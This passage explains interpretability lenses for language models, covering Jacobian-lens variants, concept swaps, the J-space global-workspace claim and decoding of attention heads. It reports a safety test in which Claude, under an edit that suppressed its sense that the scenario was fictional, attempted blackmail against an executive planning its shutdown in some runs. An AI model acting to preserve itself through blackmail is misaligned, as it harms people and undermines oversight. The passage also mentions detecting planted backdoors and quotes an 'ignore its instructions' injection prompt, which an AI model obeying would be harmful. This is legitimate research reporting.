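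Current language models use smoother functions, for which the slope times the input does not equal the output. For example, the common function SiLU, z · sigmoid(z), equals 1.76 at z = 2, but its slope there is 1.09, and 1.09 · 2 = 2.18. A "detached" Jacobian fixes this by treating the factor sigmoid(z) = 0.88 as a constant during differentiation, so that the slope is 0.88 and 0.88 · 2 = 1.76. Treating the other input-dependent factors the same way gives a matrix that accounts for one output on one input. Unlike the Jacobian lens, this matrix measures what a state contributed to that particular output, and it cannot be reused for another prompt.

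### What the average favours

Averaging matrices is not neutral, and Ostrow and colleagues worked out in October 2026 which directions survive it. For a direction v of length 1, they split the strength of the averaged response into three factors:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v).

The magnitude a is the average size of the change in the final states after a small push along v. It is large for directions that grow from layer to layer or persist over many positions. Lag coherence, ρ_τ, and context coherence, ρ_c, are both between 0 and 1. Lag coherence measures how consistent the push's effect is at different distances from its source, and context coherence measures how consistent the effect is across different texts.

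Suppose a push along v moves the final state by (2, 0) at both of the next two positions in one text, and by (0, 2) at both positions in another. The magnitude is 2, and lag coherence is 1 because the effect is the same at both positions within each text. The average over the two texts is (1, 1), which has length 1.41, so context coherence is 1.41 / 2, or 0.71. If the effect within each text instead alternated between (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the average would be zero and the direction would not appear in the lens, however strongly it influenced the model.

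A document's topic changes slowly, so it should survive, while a word's grammatical category changes from one word to the next and should mostly cancel. Anything whose effect depends on context should also mostly cancel. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt that includes "today is opposite day", after which the model has to process familiar features differently. They also show that none of the three factors depends on how much of the activation variance a direction explains. The theory is therefore compatible with a J-space that has under 10% of the variance, but it does not predict that figure.

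They tested the predictions on small two-layer transformers, which had to track three hidden variables, each moving around a ring of states, and predict the next token. In one experiment, the variables had different probabilities of persisting at each step (0.8, 0.9 and 0.95), and the lens ranked them in that order. In another, the variables moved around the ring at different speeds, which lowers lag coherence. The predicted order held in every training run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. The results for context coherence also followed the predicted order but were noisier. These were toy tasks with known variables, so how well the three factors predict what the lens shows in a large model remains open.

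The theory also leaves out the term for the current position, t, which the original lens includes, because Ostrow and colleagues start their average at t + 1. Yan and colleagues, who had studied real Jacobians in August, found that this term is one of the largest. They measured the squared size of the Jacobian, which they called energy, for every pair of positions in Qwen3-8B. A small fraction of the pairs accounts for most of the total energy, increasingly so at later layers. Some of these strong pairs have a source and target at the same position or close together, and they mostly help prepare the next token. The rest involve a few special positions that either influence many later positions or are influenced by many earlier ones.

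Much of the matrix concerns the immediate next token, and a good share of the rest comes from a few positions. The expectation over "all future positions" in the definition is therefore misleading about what dominates the matrix.

### Changing how the matrix is estimated

If most pairs contribute little, leaving them out might reduce noise. Yan and colleagues rebuilt the lens for Qwen3-8B from 200 texts, each time using only some of the pairs. They tested it on six kinds of prompt, including multi-hop questions, which require an unstated intermediate answer. They counted how many consecutive layers at the end of the model rank the correct next token first, and how many combinations of layer and position have an intermediate concept among the lens's ten highest-ranked tokens.

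| Position pairs used | Layers with correct next token | Concept appearances, all tasks | Concept appearances, multi-hop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All (original lens) | 0.94 | 18.71 | 16.58 |
| Strongest 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 | 16.35 |
| Strongest 1% | 0.98 | 16.45 | 13.26 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 | 13.28 |
| Same position excluded | 0.63 | 15.02 | 16.75 |

Keeping the strongest 20% raises the overall count by 18%, but about 40% of that gain comes from multilingual prompts, and multi-hop questions do not benefit. Multi-hop questions are also the only task where excluding the same position does no harm. This suggests that intermediate answers depend more than the other concepts on effects on later positions, which the strength filter does not particularly favour. Yan and colleagues, who describe the work as unfinished, had hoped to separate next-token reading from concept reading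 by masking pairs. They conclude that the two are harder to separate than the energy maps suggested.

*R-Lens*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, keeps all the pairs but changes the backward pass. Its premise is that errors build up as derivatives pass through many layers, which would explain why early readings contain so many unrelated tokens. It borrows rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing credit for an output among a network's inputs. The rules resemble those behind detached Jacobians. The backward pass treats the denominator in each normalisation and the sigmoid factor in SiLU as constants. At z = −2, this changes the slope of SiLU from −0.09 to 0.12. Where an MLP multiplies two numbers, each gets half the credit. For 3 · 4 = 12, ordinary derivatives would assign 12 to each factor, while the modified rule assigns 6. The backward pass through attention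 is unchanged.

The R-lens finds intermediate concepts earlier than the original lens in most of the models tested. In "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", it shows "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the original lens. For "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", "basketball" appears at layer 4 instead of layer 20. In tests covering multi-hop questions, translation, misspellings, rhymes and implied concepts, the advantage grew with model size and was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. The smallest models showed no advantage. For models that route each token through a selection of sub-networks, some fits also involved trying several values of an extra constant, tuning that the original lens does not have.

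The post presents these results as proof that early layers hold content a lens can put into words, which is probably too strong a conclusion. A layer 2 state above the word "sushi" identifies the word, and the matrix summarises what the later layers do with that state, which may include looking up where sushi comes from. "Japan" could then be on the list because the matrix supplied the association, even if the state did not yet contain it.

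The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, combines the modified backward pass with a different kind of filtering. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, it sorts the hidden states at each layer into eight clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each cluster, and adds the eight matrices using weights that can be negative. The weights are chosen to make the lens show the intermediate step in a set of labelled tasks. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the intermediate step is "heart". Clusters with incoherent readings get small or negative weights.

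This step makes the method's matrix depend partly on a decoding objective, so the method differs less from the tuned lens than the Jacobian lens does. But only eight numbers per layer come from the labelled tasks, so the method is far less able to fit accidental correlations than a full trained matrix.

The clearest measurements of its benefit come from a search for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours switched on by a secret trigger in the prompt. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs* planted several in Qwen3.5-4B, compared the altered model's weights with the original's, and used different lenses to turn the main directions of change into words. With the J++-lens, a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked higher than with the logit lens in all 12 settings, and was among the top ten in 11. The original Jacobian lens improved the typical rank within a layer in 10 settings, but it rarely improved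 the combined ranking because it promoted the same unrelated tokens at many layers. Both lenses gave mixed results when the input was a difference between activations instead of weights. These experiments don't directly test how well the lenses read ordinary hidden states.

Ostrow and colleagues propose a variant designed to detect effects that cancel out in the plain average. It multiplies the Jacobian at distance τ by exp(−iωτ) before averaging, where ω is a frequency. At ω = π the weights alternate between −1 and 1, so an effect that flips sign at every position, as in the example above, adds up. In the toy transformers, different values of ω picked out variables that changed at corresponding speeds. If the same holds in language models, this lens might show syntax and other information that changes from word to word.

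Gurnee and colleagues report that their qualitative results from the original design still hold after several changes, including using fewer texts, omitting future positions and freezing attention patterns during differentiation.

### Concepts longer than one token

All these variants end with W_U, so they are limited to single tokens. When the model splits a word into pieces, adding up the pieces' vectors doesn't obviously work. The second piece normally becomes likely only after the first has appeared in the text, so its average effect over general text is a poor guide to the whole word. The original paper extends the method to words and phrases of several tokens, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs* cites a later study of the problem.

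A simpler approach is to describe a concept with many single-token words. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) do this for four kinds of uncertainty (ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and a general category). For each kind, they collect one set of words that express uncertainty and another set that express certainty. They average the J-lens vectors in each set and subtract one average from the other, which removes what the two sets have in common. Projecting a hidden state onto this direction gives a score for that kind of uncertainty at each token.

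Some evidence suggests that the categories correspond to something in the model. When Braun and colleagues compared prompts that induce a kind of uncertainty without naming it, the Jacobian lens decoded the differences as fitting words, such as "ambiguous" for ambiguity and "controversial" for conflicting evidence. Their final score predicted wrong answers better than established methods across three reasoning models and four benchmarks. But the score also includes the entropy of the model's output probabilities, so the result does not show how much the J-lens directions contributed.

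Pooling works for concepts with many common near-synonyms. It helps little with a rare chemical or a person's full name, and it does not help with relations between things.

### Models that reuse their layers

Looped transformers pass the hidden state through the same block of layers several times. When the lens fails to carry states to the final layer, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* treats that failure as information about the architecture.

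When a model passes its state through the same block several times, a layer in that block has no fixed distance from the output, which is likely to cause trouble for the lens. Suppose each pass rotates the state by 90 degrees. With one, two, three or four passes remaining, the Jacobians are rotations by 90, 180, 270 and 360 degrees, and their average is zero. A single matrix fitted across all the passes would therefore be zero, even though every pass is exactly linear. Fitting a separate matrix for each pass would avoid this cancellation, but it would require more matrices and treat a shared layer as several different ones.

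## Do the words found by the Jacobian lens take part in the model's reasoning?

A word can appear in a lens reading without affecting the answer. Because the Jacobian lens averages over many texts, a high score for "spider" does not show that the model is using the idea of a spider in the current text. To test that, researchers have to change the word inside the running model and check the effect on the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports many experiments of this kind, most of which use a coordinate swap.

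### The coordinate swap

A swap needs two J-lens vectors: v_s for the source word, which the state already contains, and v_t for the target word that will take its place. The first step is to find the combination c_s v_s + c_t v_t that comes closest to the hidden state h. The numbers c_s and c_t are the state's coordinates on the two vectors. Exchanging them gives

h_patched = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s).

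Suppose "spider" has the vector (1, 0, 0), "ant" has the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the state is (3.6, 0.8, 5). The coordinates are 3 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", because 3 · (1, 0, 0) + 1 · (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.6, 0.8, 0). Swapping the coordinates gives 1 for "spider" and 3 for "ant", which changes the state to (2.8, 2.4, 5). The third number stays the same because both vectors have a zero in that position.

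Coordinates differ from lens scores, which are dot products. A state made only of the "spider" vector would still get a positive score for "ant", since the two words' vectors overlap, but its "ant" coordinate would be zero.

The size of the edit depends on c_s − c_t, so a swap does almost nothing when the source word is barely present. Gurnee and colleagues usually apply the swap at every token position and over a range of layers, because attention heads could otherwise pick up the original word from an unedited position.

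### From spider to ant

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Gurnee and colleagues replace "spider" with "ant", the model's top answer changes from 8 to 6.

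The lens defines the "ant" vector so that pushing a state along it should make the model more likely to say "ant". That definition doesn't imply that the push should make the model say "6", so when the model says "6", the later layers must have used the new direction to look up a fact about ants.

Swaps can also change a plan. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 writes "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens already shows "fight" at the start of that second line. When "fight" is swapped for "light", the couplet ends in "morning light". The model changes "coming" to "morning" before it reaches the rhyme, so the planned ending influences the words before it. Another prompt asks in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping them for "long" and "longer" changes the model's answer from the Chinese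 word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long".

*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, reproduces the spider reading on Gemma-3-4b, an open 34-layer model from Google. "Spiders" is the lens's top word from layer 22 to layer 24, and words such as "legs" and "claws" follow at layer 25. One would expect this order if the model first identified the animal, but only an intervention can show that the later step depends on the earlier one.

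### Two-hop questions and arithmetic

Single examples could be unrepresentative, so Gurnee and colleagues ran the swap on 50 factual prompts with a known intermediate step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. A swap counted as a success only if the model's top output became the answer that fits the replacement, which an edit that merely damaged the state would rarely produce. Swaps succeeded on 54% of prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

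These results could also arise if the "spider" vector contained a little of "8" and the "ant" vector a little of "6", because the swap would then exchange the answers directly. To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves and compared the effects at different depths. If the intermediate swap worked by exchanging the answers, both swaps should act at the same depth. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier. This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has worked out the answer, at least in the cases where the swap works.

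Longer calculations show a similar order. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 must compute 21, then 42, then 49. All three numbers rise together in the lens rankings through the early middle layers, then separate about 71% of the way through the model. 21 ranks first, 42 replaces it about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 ranks first only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues also patched activations at different layers and found that the computation depended on the same depths.

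### Is the readable part special?

Successful swaps show that J-lens vectors influence reasoning, but other directions carrying the same concept might work just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens. For a concept such as China, they averaged hidden states over prompts that imply it through different clues and questions, then subtracted the average over all concepts. The resulting vector, called a probe, should contain whatever the model represents about China, whether or not the lens can read it.

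They then split each probe into its J-space part, built from 25 J-lens vectors, and the remainder. They repeated the swap with each part on 90 two-hop prompts.

| What the swap exchanges | Share of the probe's variance | Prompts where the answer changes as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two words' J-lens vectors | – | 60% |
| J-space part of the probes | about 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder of the probes | about 85–90% | 28% |
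| Remainder, with J-lens coordinates fixed | about 85–90% | 6% |

In the last row, the experimenters held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their values from an unedited run. The success rate fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect depends on later layers turning its content back into J-lens directions. The model seems to hold much information about China that has little direct effect on its answers to these questions.

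Some advantage for the J-space part is expected, because the lens selects directions with large average effects on the output. A related experiment suggests that the advantage doesn't come only from stronger edits. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They then swapped in a different item, rescaling all the edits to the same size. Swapping the J-space parts, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, brought the new item into the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders did so in 5% of trials, and in none when the J-lens coordinates were held fixed.

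### When the same swap has to serve different questions

If the model uses a single representation of France, replacing it with the one for China should change the answers to questions about the capital, the language and the continent. For this pair, the same edit changed all three answers. Gurnee and colleagues then tried 16 question types covering countries, months, animals and number words, with 12 swaps for each type. Only 76 of the 192 swaps (40%) made the correct new answer the model's top prediction.

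Doubling the size of the edit raised the total to 101. In the toy example above, a double edit would move the coordinates from 3 and 1 to −1 and 5, beyond the 1 and 3 that a simple exchange would give. *J-Space* describes the result as evidence that the model reuses a concept across questions, but not as evidence that the concept fully controls the answer.

Swaps tended to fail when the source word's J-lens vector had a low cosine similarity to the hidden state before the edit, as expected from the swap formula. Countries had the highest similarity and changed most reliably, while number words had the lowest and changed poorly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them within it in directions that don't match the number tokens. The first explanation is less likely to hold for every task, since 21 and 42 were easy to read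 in the arithmetic example.

### Tasks that ignore the swap

Some tasks do not depend on a word even when the lens shows it clearly. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages that never name the language they are written in. For a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's intermediate states at the positions of the accompanying question. The model then identified the language as French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence.

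Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the lens at similar rates in all of these tasks. A correct reading therefore doesn't show that the model is using the name for its current task. A Spanish passage contains plenty of other evidence about its language, so a model can continue it without needing the name.

In other cases, the readable word appears only when the task requires it. Models track line length to decide where to break lines, but when Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with regular line breaks, the lens showed no numbers. When the model was asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it had to give only the first letter of the count, the same edit changed "F" to "S". The edit did not affect where the model broke its lines.

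### Removing words instead of exchanging them

A swap changes one chosen concept. To see what depends on the J-space more generally, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, over a range of layers. They kept the direction for any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the edit would not just delete the answer. When the edit covered the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-hop questions fell from near-perfect to near zero. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

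Scores on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, grammar judgements and finding an answer in a given passage hardly changed. Scores on translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and trivia questions fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Scores on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

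Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic and flexible processing. The results also fit fairly well with a simpler division, between choosing or copying an answer and producing one. Multiple-choice exams and trivia questions both test factual knowledge, yet only the trivia scores fell. The written-out mathematics and the ordinary text are exceptions, since the model has to generate both. Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it does not need the J-space, but then the finding that automatic tasks don't need it would be true by definition.

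Removing the directions for particular words can also change a decision. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns that the executive planning to shut it down is having an affair. The lens shows words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model reads the scenario. Gurnee and colleagues removed 28 directions for such words. The model's output then described the scenario as a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. It still refused to blackmail the executive in the large majority of runs, usually on ethical grounds, so recognizing the test was only one reason it behaved well.

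### Results on open models

Outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on Claude because its weights are not public. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. His account appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), a set of responses that Anthropic invited.

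In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid ran eleven kinds of experiment on three open models. These were Qwen3.6-27B, which is a standard transformer, and two much smaller looped transformers, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125.

| Swap experiment | Claude | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-hop questions (90 prompts) | 60–61% | 52% | 29% | 6% |
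| One concept, different questions (192 swaps) | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| Naming a swapped item (top five outputs) | 59–88% | 69% | 80% | 98% |

The two-hop scores partly reflect how well each model can do the task. Without a swap, Qwen answered 57 of the 90 questions correctly, Ouro 43 and Huginn 25. Qwen's 47 successful swaps are therefore fairly close to what one could expect, while Huginn's 5 are weak evidence about the lens. For questions the model had answered correctly, Wang and Reid also removed the direction for the concept each question was about. Between 61% and 72% of the answers stayed correct, compared with 100% when they removed the direction for an unrelated word.

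Some of the results on Claude did not fully replicate on other models. Gurnee and colleagues had found that if they added the J-lens vector for a word such as "lightning" to the user's message, Claude usually reported that word when asked what thought someone had put into its activations. On Qwen, none of the 101 words tested ranked higher than 173rd in the output. Ouro gave the added word as its top answer in 31% of cases, and Huginn never did. The name of a passage's language was also readable in every task on Claude, but on Qwen it was readable only when the task made it relevant.

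The Ouro experiments show how a model can undo an edit. Ouro passes its state through 48 layers four times. When Wang and Reid swapped concepts in the second pass only, 21% of swaps succeeded, compared with 38% when they repeated the edit in every later pass. In the failed trials, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of the second pass but dropped to 44 by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place. The later passes apparently recomputed the original concept from the text. Doubling the edit, which had helped on Claude, cut Ouro's success rate from 38% to 7%.

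Narrow edits can also miss a real dependence. Removing a single concept's direction in Ouro's second pass left all 42 previously correct answers unchanged, but removing ten directions there left only 6 of them unchanged. In the Spanish passages, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged only one pair of words. Continuing the text does not depend on the "Spanish" vector alone, but it may still depend on a wider set of J-lens directions.

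### A global workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues interpret their results through global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness originated by the psychologist Bernard Baars. It describes the brain as many specialised processes running in parallel, mostly without awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared space of limited capacity that all these processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space plays a similar role in language models. The model can report what the J-space contains, bring concepts into it on request, reason with them and use them for many tasks, while routine processing continues without it. They also found that in the middle layers, MLPs amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Their claim is about function, and they take no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences. They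 also acknowledge that a transformer has no clear counterpart to the brain's separate processors or feedback loops.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain. In humans, information enters the workspace in a sudden, all-or-nothing way. They consider this not yet fully demonstrated in Claude, although later tests with ambiguous inputs gave some evidence for it. The J-space also seemed too large, with about 25 active vectors against three or four items in human working memory, but in further tests only about six unrelated words from a list were readable at once. The J-space still has no dedicated units, and Claude lacks self-sustaining activity, a body and lasting memory of past conversations. *J-Space* offers a more modest explanation,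 that a shared format is useful to any system that has to keep intermediate results available for later steps.

In their own list test, Wang and Reid could read fewer than one word at a time from Qwen by rank, and about two with the sparse decomposition. The smallest model scored highest, so they attribute the low numbers to the lens rather than to the models' memory. They argue that the lens cannot detect content that is not currently influencing the next token, and so cannot distinguish an absent concept from an idle one. This claim is probably too strong, because the lens's matrix averages effects over other texts and later positions. When Sonnet 4.5 copied an unrelated sentence with instructions to concentrate on citrus fruits, the lens showed "orange", although the word did not belong in the sentence. But the lens can still miss a concept that the model stores in a form with little average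 effect on its output, so the absence of a word is much weaker evidence than a successful swap.

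## What can be read from a single attention head?

A word that appears in the residual stream could have come from any earlier part of the model. Decoding the heads one at a time might show where it entered and what each head contributes. GPT-2 Small, the model used in most of the early experiments, has 144 heads to decode, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

### One small term in a large sum

Because the residual stream is a running sum, each token's final score is also a sum, leaving normalisation aside. If u is the token's row of W_U,

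u · h_final = u · embedding + Σ u · (head outputs) + Σ u · (MLP outputs).

Multiplying one head's output by W_U gives that head's direct contribution to every token's score, not the model's prediction. Suppose the rest of the model gives "Paris" a score of 5 and "London" a score of 1, and one head adds 0 to "Paris" and 1 to "London". Reading the head gives "London", which correctly describes its contribution even though the final scores are 5 and 2 and the model answers "Paris".

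The direct contribution also leaves out everything that later layers do with the head's output. An early head may write a vector that hardly changes any token's score but that an MLP several layers later uses to look up a fact. Training never fitted W_U to decode such vectors. Heads are also much narrower than the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, each one compresses the states it attends to into 64 numbers before writing back to the 768-dimensional stream. Its outputs therefore vary in only 64 dimensions, which need not line up with the directions for any particular words.

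### Reading heads with the unembedding matrix

In *Memory Injections*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023) applied W_U and softmax directly to head outputs to find out why GPT-2 does worse when a prompt describes its subject instead of naming it. They wrote 106 pairs of prompts, such as "George Washington fought in the" and "The first president of the United States fought in the", and generated another 1,000 pairs from an existing question dataset. On the hand-written pairs, GPT-2 Small gives the correct next token an average probability of 0.157 when the prompt names the subject and 0.087 when it does not.

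Some heads give very readable token lists. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (Sakarvadia, 2024), a master's thesis that extends this work, prints the top 30 tokens for several heads. For "Russia is mostly located on the continent of", head 8 in layer 9 returns "Moscow", "Russian" and "Kremlin". When the prompt says "The largest country in the world" instead of "Russia", the same head returns a comma, a line break and "the". For a prompt asking who assassinated John F. Kennedy, head 0 in layer 10 ranks "Oswald" eighth. When the prompt calls Kennedy "the 35th president of the United States", "Oswald" is missing from the list.

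Sakarvadia and colleagues take this as a sign that heads retrieve facts about a subject and sometimes fail when the prompt describes the subject without naming it. A simpler explanation also fits these lists. A head that attends to the word "Russia" could pass on related words, and the second prompt does not contain "Russia".

### Injecting the missing subject

To test their account, Sakarvadia and colleagues added a vector for the missing subject to one layer's attention output. They computed the vector by summing the W_U rows for the subject's tokens and multiplying the sum by a strength τ. On a prompt about the world's largest coral reef system, adding "The Great Barrier Reef" raised the probability of "Australia" by 189%. On the prompt "The highest peak in the world is located in the", adding "Mount Everest" raised the probability of "Himalayan" from 3.4% to 22.6%.

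The table shows the average change in the correct token's probability at the best layer and strength. The last column gives the range of averages for common words from six lists, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives.

| Model and prompts | Layer | τ | Missing subject | Random words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small, hand-written | 7 | 3 | +45% | −7.6% to −6.0% |
| GPT-2 Small, generated | 6 | 5 | +424% | −17.1% to +1.6% |
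| GPT-2 Large, hand-written | 14 | 10 | +68% | −9.8% to −4.4% |
| GPT-2 Large, generated | 8 | 9 | +204% | +3.5% to +17.6% |

The largest percentages come from prompts that the models can hardly answer. On the generated prompts, GPT-2 Small gives the correct token an average probability of 0.00086, and a 424% increase would raise that only to about 0.0045. Naming the subject in the prompt doesn't help on this set (0.0007), so a failure to identify the subject cannot be the main problem. The averages also exclude outliers, and each row shows the best of 180 combinations of layer and strength for GPT-2 Small or 540 for GPT-2 Large.

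The random words show that the content of the injection matters, but they are a weak control. "Reef" and "Australia" often occur together, so pushing the state towards one may make the other more likely even if later layers retrieve nothing. A better control would inject a different reef and check whether the answer changed to that reef's location, as in the swaps with the Jacobian lens. The edit also changes the sum of all the heads in a layer, so its success cannot show that any particular head caused the failure.

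In her thesis, Sakarvadia repeated the injections on seven models with three ways of encoding the subject. Rows of W_U gave an average gain of 182%, and rows of the embedding matrix gave 228%. Running the subject through the model's own layers up to the injection point gave 882% but took much more compute. This suggests that W_U matches the coordinates of middle layers poorly for writing as well as for reading, although some of the gain may come from facts about the subject that the early layers added.

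### A trained lens for each head

*Memory Injections* acknowledged that W_U may misrepresent what heads do and left a better tool to later work. In *Attention Lens*, Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023) built one by training a separate linear map for each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. Each map *L* takes the head's output *a* directly to vocabulary scores, without W_U, so the reading is softmax(*aL*). Training on Book Corpus, a collection of books, minimises the KL divergence between this reading and the model's final output, much as for the tuned lens.

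Each map replaces W_U, so it has a column for each of about 50,000 vocabulary tokens, or about 38 million parameters. All 144 maps together have about 5.5 billion parameters, some 34 times as many as the model itself. Each map took about 250,000 training steps, compared with 250 for a tuned lens, and the full set took roughly 14,400 GPU hours. Since a head's output depends on only 64 numbers, a map from those numbers to the vocabulary could give the same readings with a twelfth of the parameters.

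Sakarvadia and colleagues report that the trained lenses give richer readings than W_U and that heads often have specialised roles. Most of their printed examples come from head 8 in layer 9. For the prompt "Correct the grammar in this sentence: The apple are red", that head's lens returns a line break, an opening bracket, "and" and "a". When the prompt then tells the model to ignore its instructions and print "Nazi", the lens returns "German", "Holocaust" and "Reich". Sakarvadia and colleagues suggest that such readings could help detect malicious prompts, though an ordinary history essay would probably produce a similar list.

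They also used the lens to look for the source of a biased answer. GPT-2 Small completes "The first Black president of the United States was a member of the" with "Ku Klux Klan", and the lens for the same head shows "Confederacy" and "Confederate" among its top 50 tokens. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that the head contributes to the answer, but they did not remove it to see whether the answer changed.

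This evidence is preliminary because it consists of a few examples from one small model, with no quantitative comparison between the trained lenses and W_U. However, W_U gave the same kind of reading for this head in the Russia example, with topical words for one prompt and very common tokens for another, so the head's topical readings probably don't come entirely from training the lens.

### Could the lens be making the prediction itself?

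The training objective rewards a lens for predicting the whole model's output, regardless of what the head contributed. In the earlier example, the correct reading of the head was "London", but a lens would score better by outputting "Paris".

Like a linear shortcut, a head lens can rely on correlation alone. If a head writes some signal whenever the text is about France, the lens can learn to return "Paris", even if the head has no effect on that word's score. Sakarvadia and colleagues suspected that a head lens should be trained for relevance to the input rather than agreement with the output, but they had not yet trained one that way.

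A direct control is to edit the head's output just enough to remove "Paris" from the lens's reading, let the rest of the model run, and measure the model's own score for "Paris". If the score falls no more than after a random edit of the same size, the word came from the lens. Sakarvadia and colleagues planned to run a test of this kind, which Belrose and colleagues had used on the tuned lens. A second control is to train an identical lens on 64 random combinations of the residual stream's coordinates. If that lens returned the same words, the original reading would be weak evidence about the head.

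Removing the entire head is simpler but harder to interpret. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments that do this by setting a head's output to zero or to its average. Later parts of the model can compensate for the missing head. Two heads can also do the same job, so that removing either has little effect but removing both has a large one. A drop in the word's score is therefore good evidence that the head mattered, but no change is much weaker evidence that it didn't.

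### Sparse decomposition of head outputs

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) consider Attention Lens too computationally demanding for models with billions of parameters. Their method, presented in *Head Pursuit*, uses W_U and requires no training. It collects one head's outputs over many prompts and finds the token whose row of W_U best matches them overall. It then subtracts the part of the outputs that this row can explain and repeats the search on the remainder, refitting the outputs to all the chosen rows at each step. The first step, applied to a single output, amounts to the logit lens.

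This reduces near-duplicates, as the sparse decomposition into J-lens vectors does. The difference is visible in four heads of Mistral-7B, an open model, on trivia questions.

| Head | Sparse decomposition | Logit lens, most frequent top tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 18, head 27 | COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden, Clinton | vaccine, Covid, pandemic, COVID, Soviet |
| Layer 24, head 20 | British, American, European, German, English | American, Americans, California, America, American |
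| Layer 25, head 14 | December, July, April, October, February | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |
| Layer 30, head 28 | 9, 1, 3, 7, five | 8, u, u, n, 9 |

These are selected examples from the second half of the model, where W_U works best. But Basile and colleagues also tested whether the heads affect the model's answers. They ranked heads by how well country names alone could reconstruct their outputs, then reversed the sign of the top-ranked heads' outputs while the model answered questions. Reversing eight or more of the model's roughly 1,000 heads made it noticeably worse at questions whose answer is a country, while its performance on other questions declined more slowly. Reversing random heads had no significant effect, and reversing heads chosen with the logit lens affected both kinds of question equally.

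When LLaVA-NeXT-7B captioned images, reversing 16 heads chosen for colour words cut the number of colour words to 18% of the original. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". Reversing heads chosen with the logit lens cut the number only to 76%, and reversing random heads did not reduce it.

This method is never trained on the model's final answers, so it cannot learn to supply them as a trained lens can. The interventions also show that the chosen heads influence the words in question. However, reversing a head is a stronger intervention than removing it, because a reversed head pushes against its usual words. The decomposition can still find only content that lies along the rows of W_U.

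### Reading a head from its weights

A head's value and output matrices multiply into a single matrix, W_VO, which determines what the head writes about each position it attends to. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turn this matrix into a table of token pairs without running the model:

M = E · W_VO · U,

where E holds the token embeddings and U is the unembedding matrix, with one column per token. Suppose the embedding of "France" is (1, 0) and W_VO turns it into (0, 2). If the columns for "Paris" and "Cairo" are (0, 1) and (1, 0), France's entries are 2 for "Paris" and 0 for "Cairo".

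To find heads that map countries to capitals, Elhelo and Geva count how often the capital is among the highest entries in its country's row. The cutoff is the top 10 in most of their models and the top 25 in Llama-3.1, which has a larger vocabulary. A head qualifies if the capital makes the cutoff for at least 15% of the pairs. They do this for 20 relations in six models.

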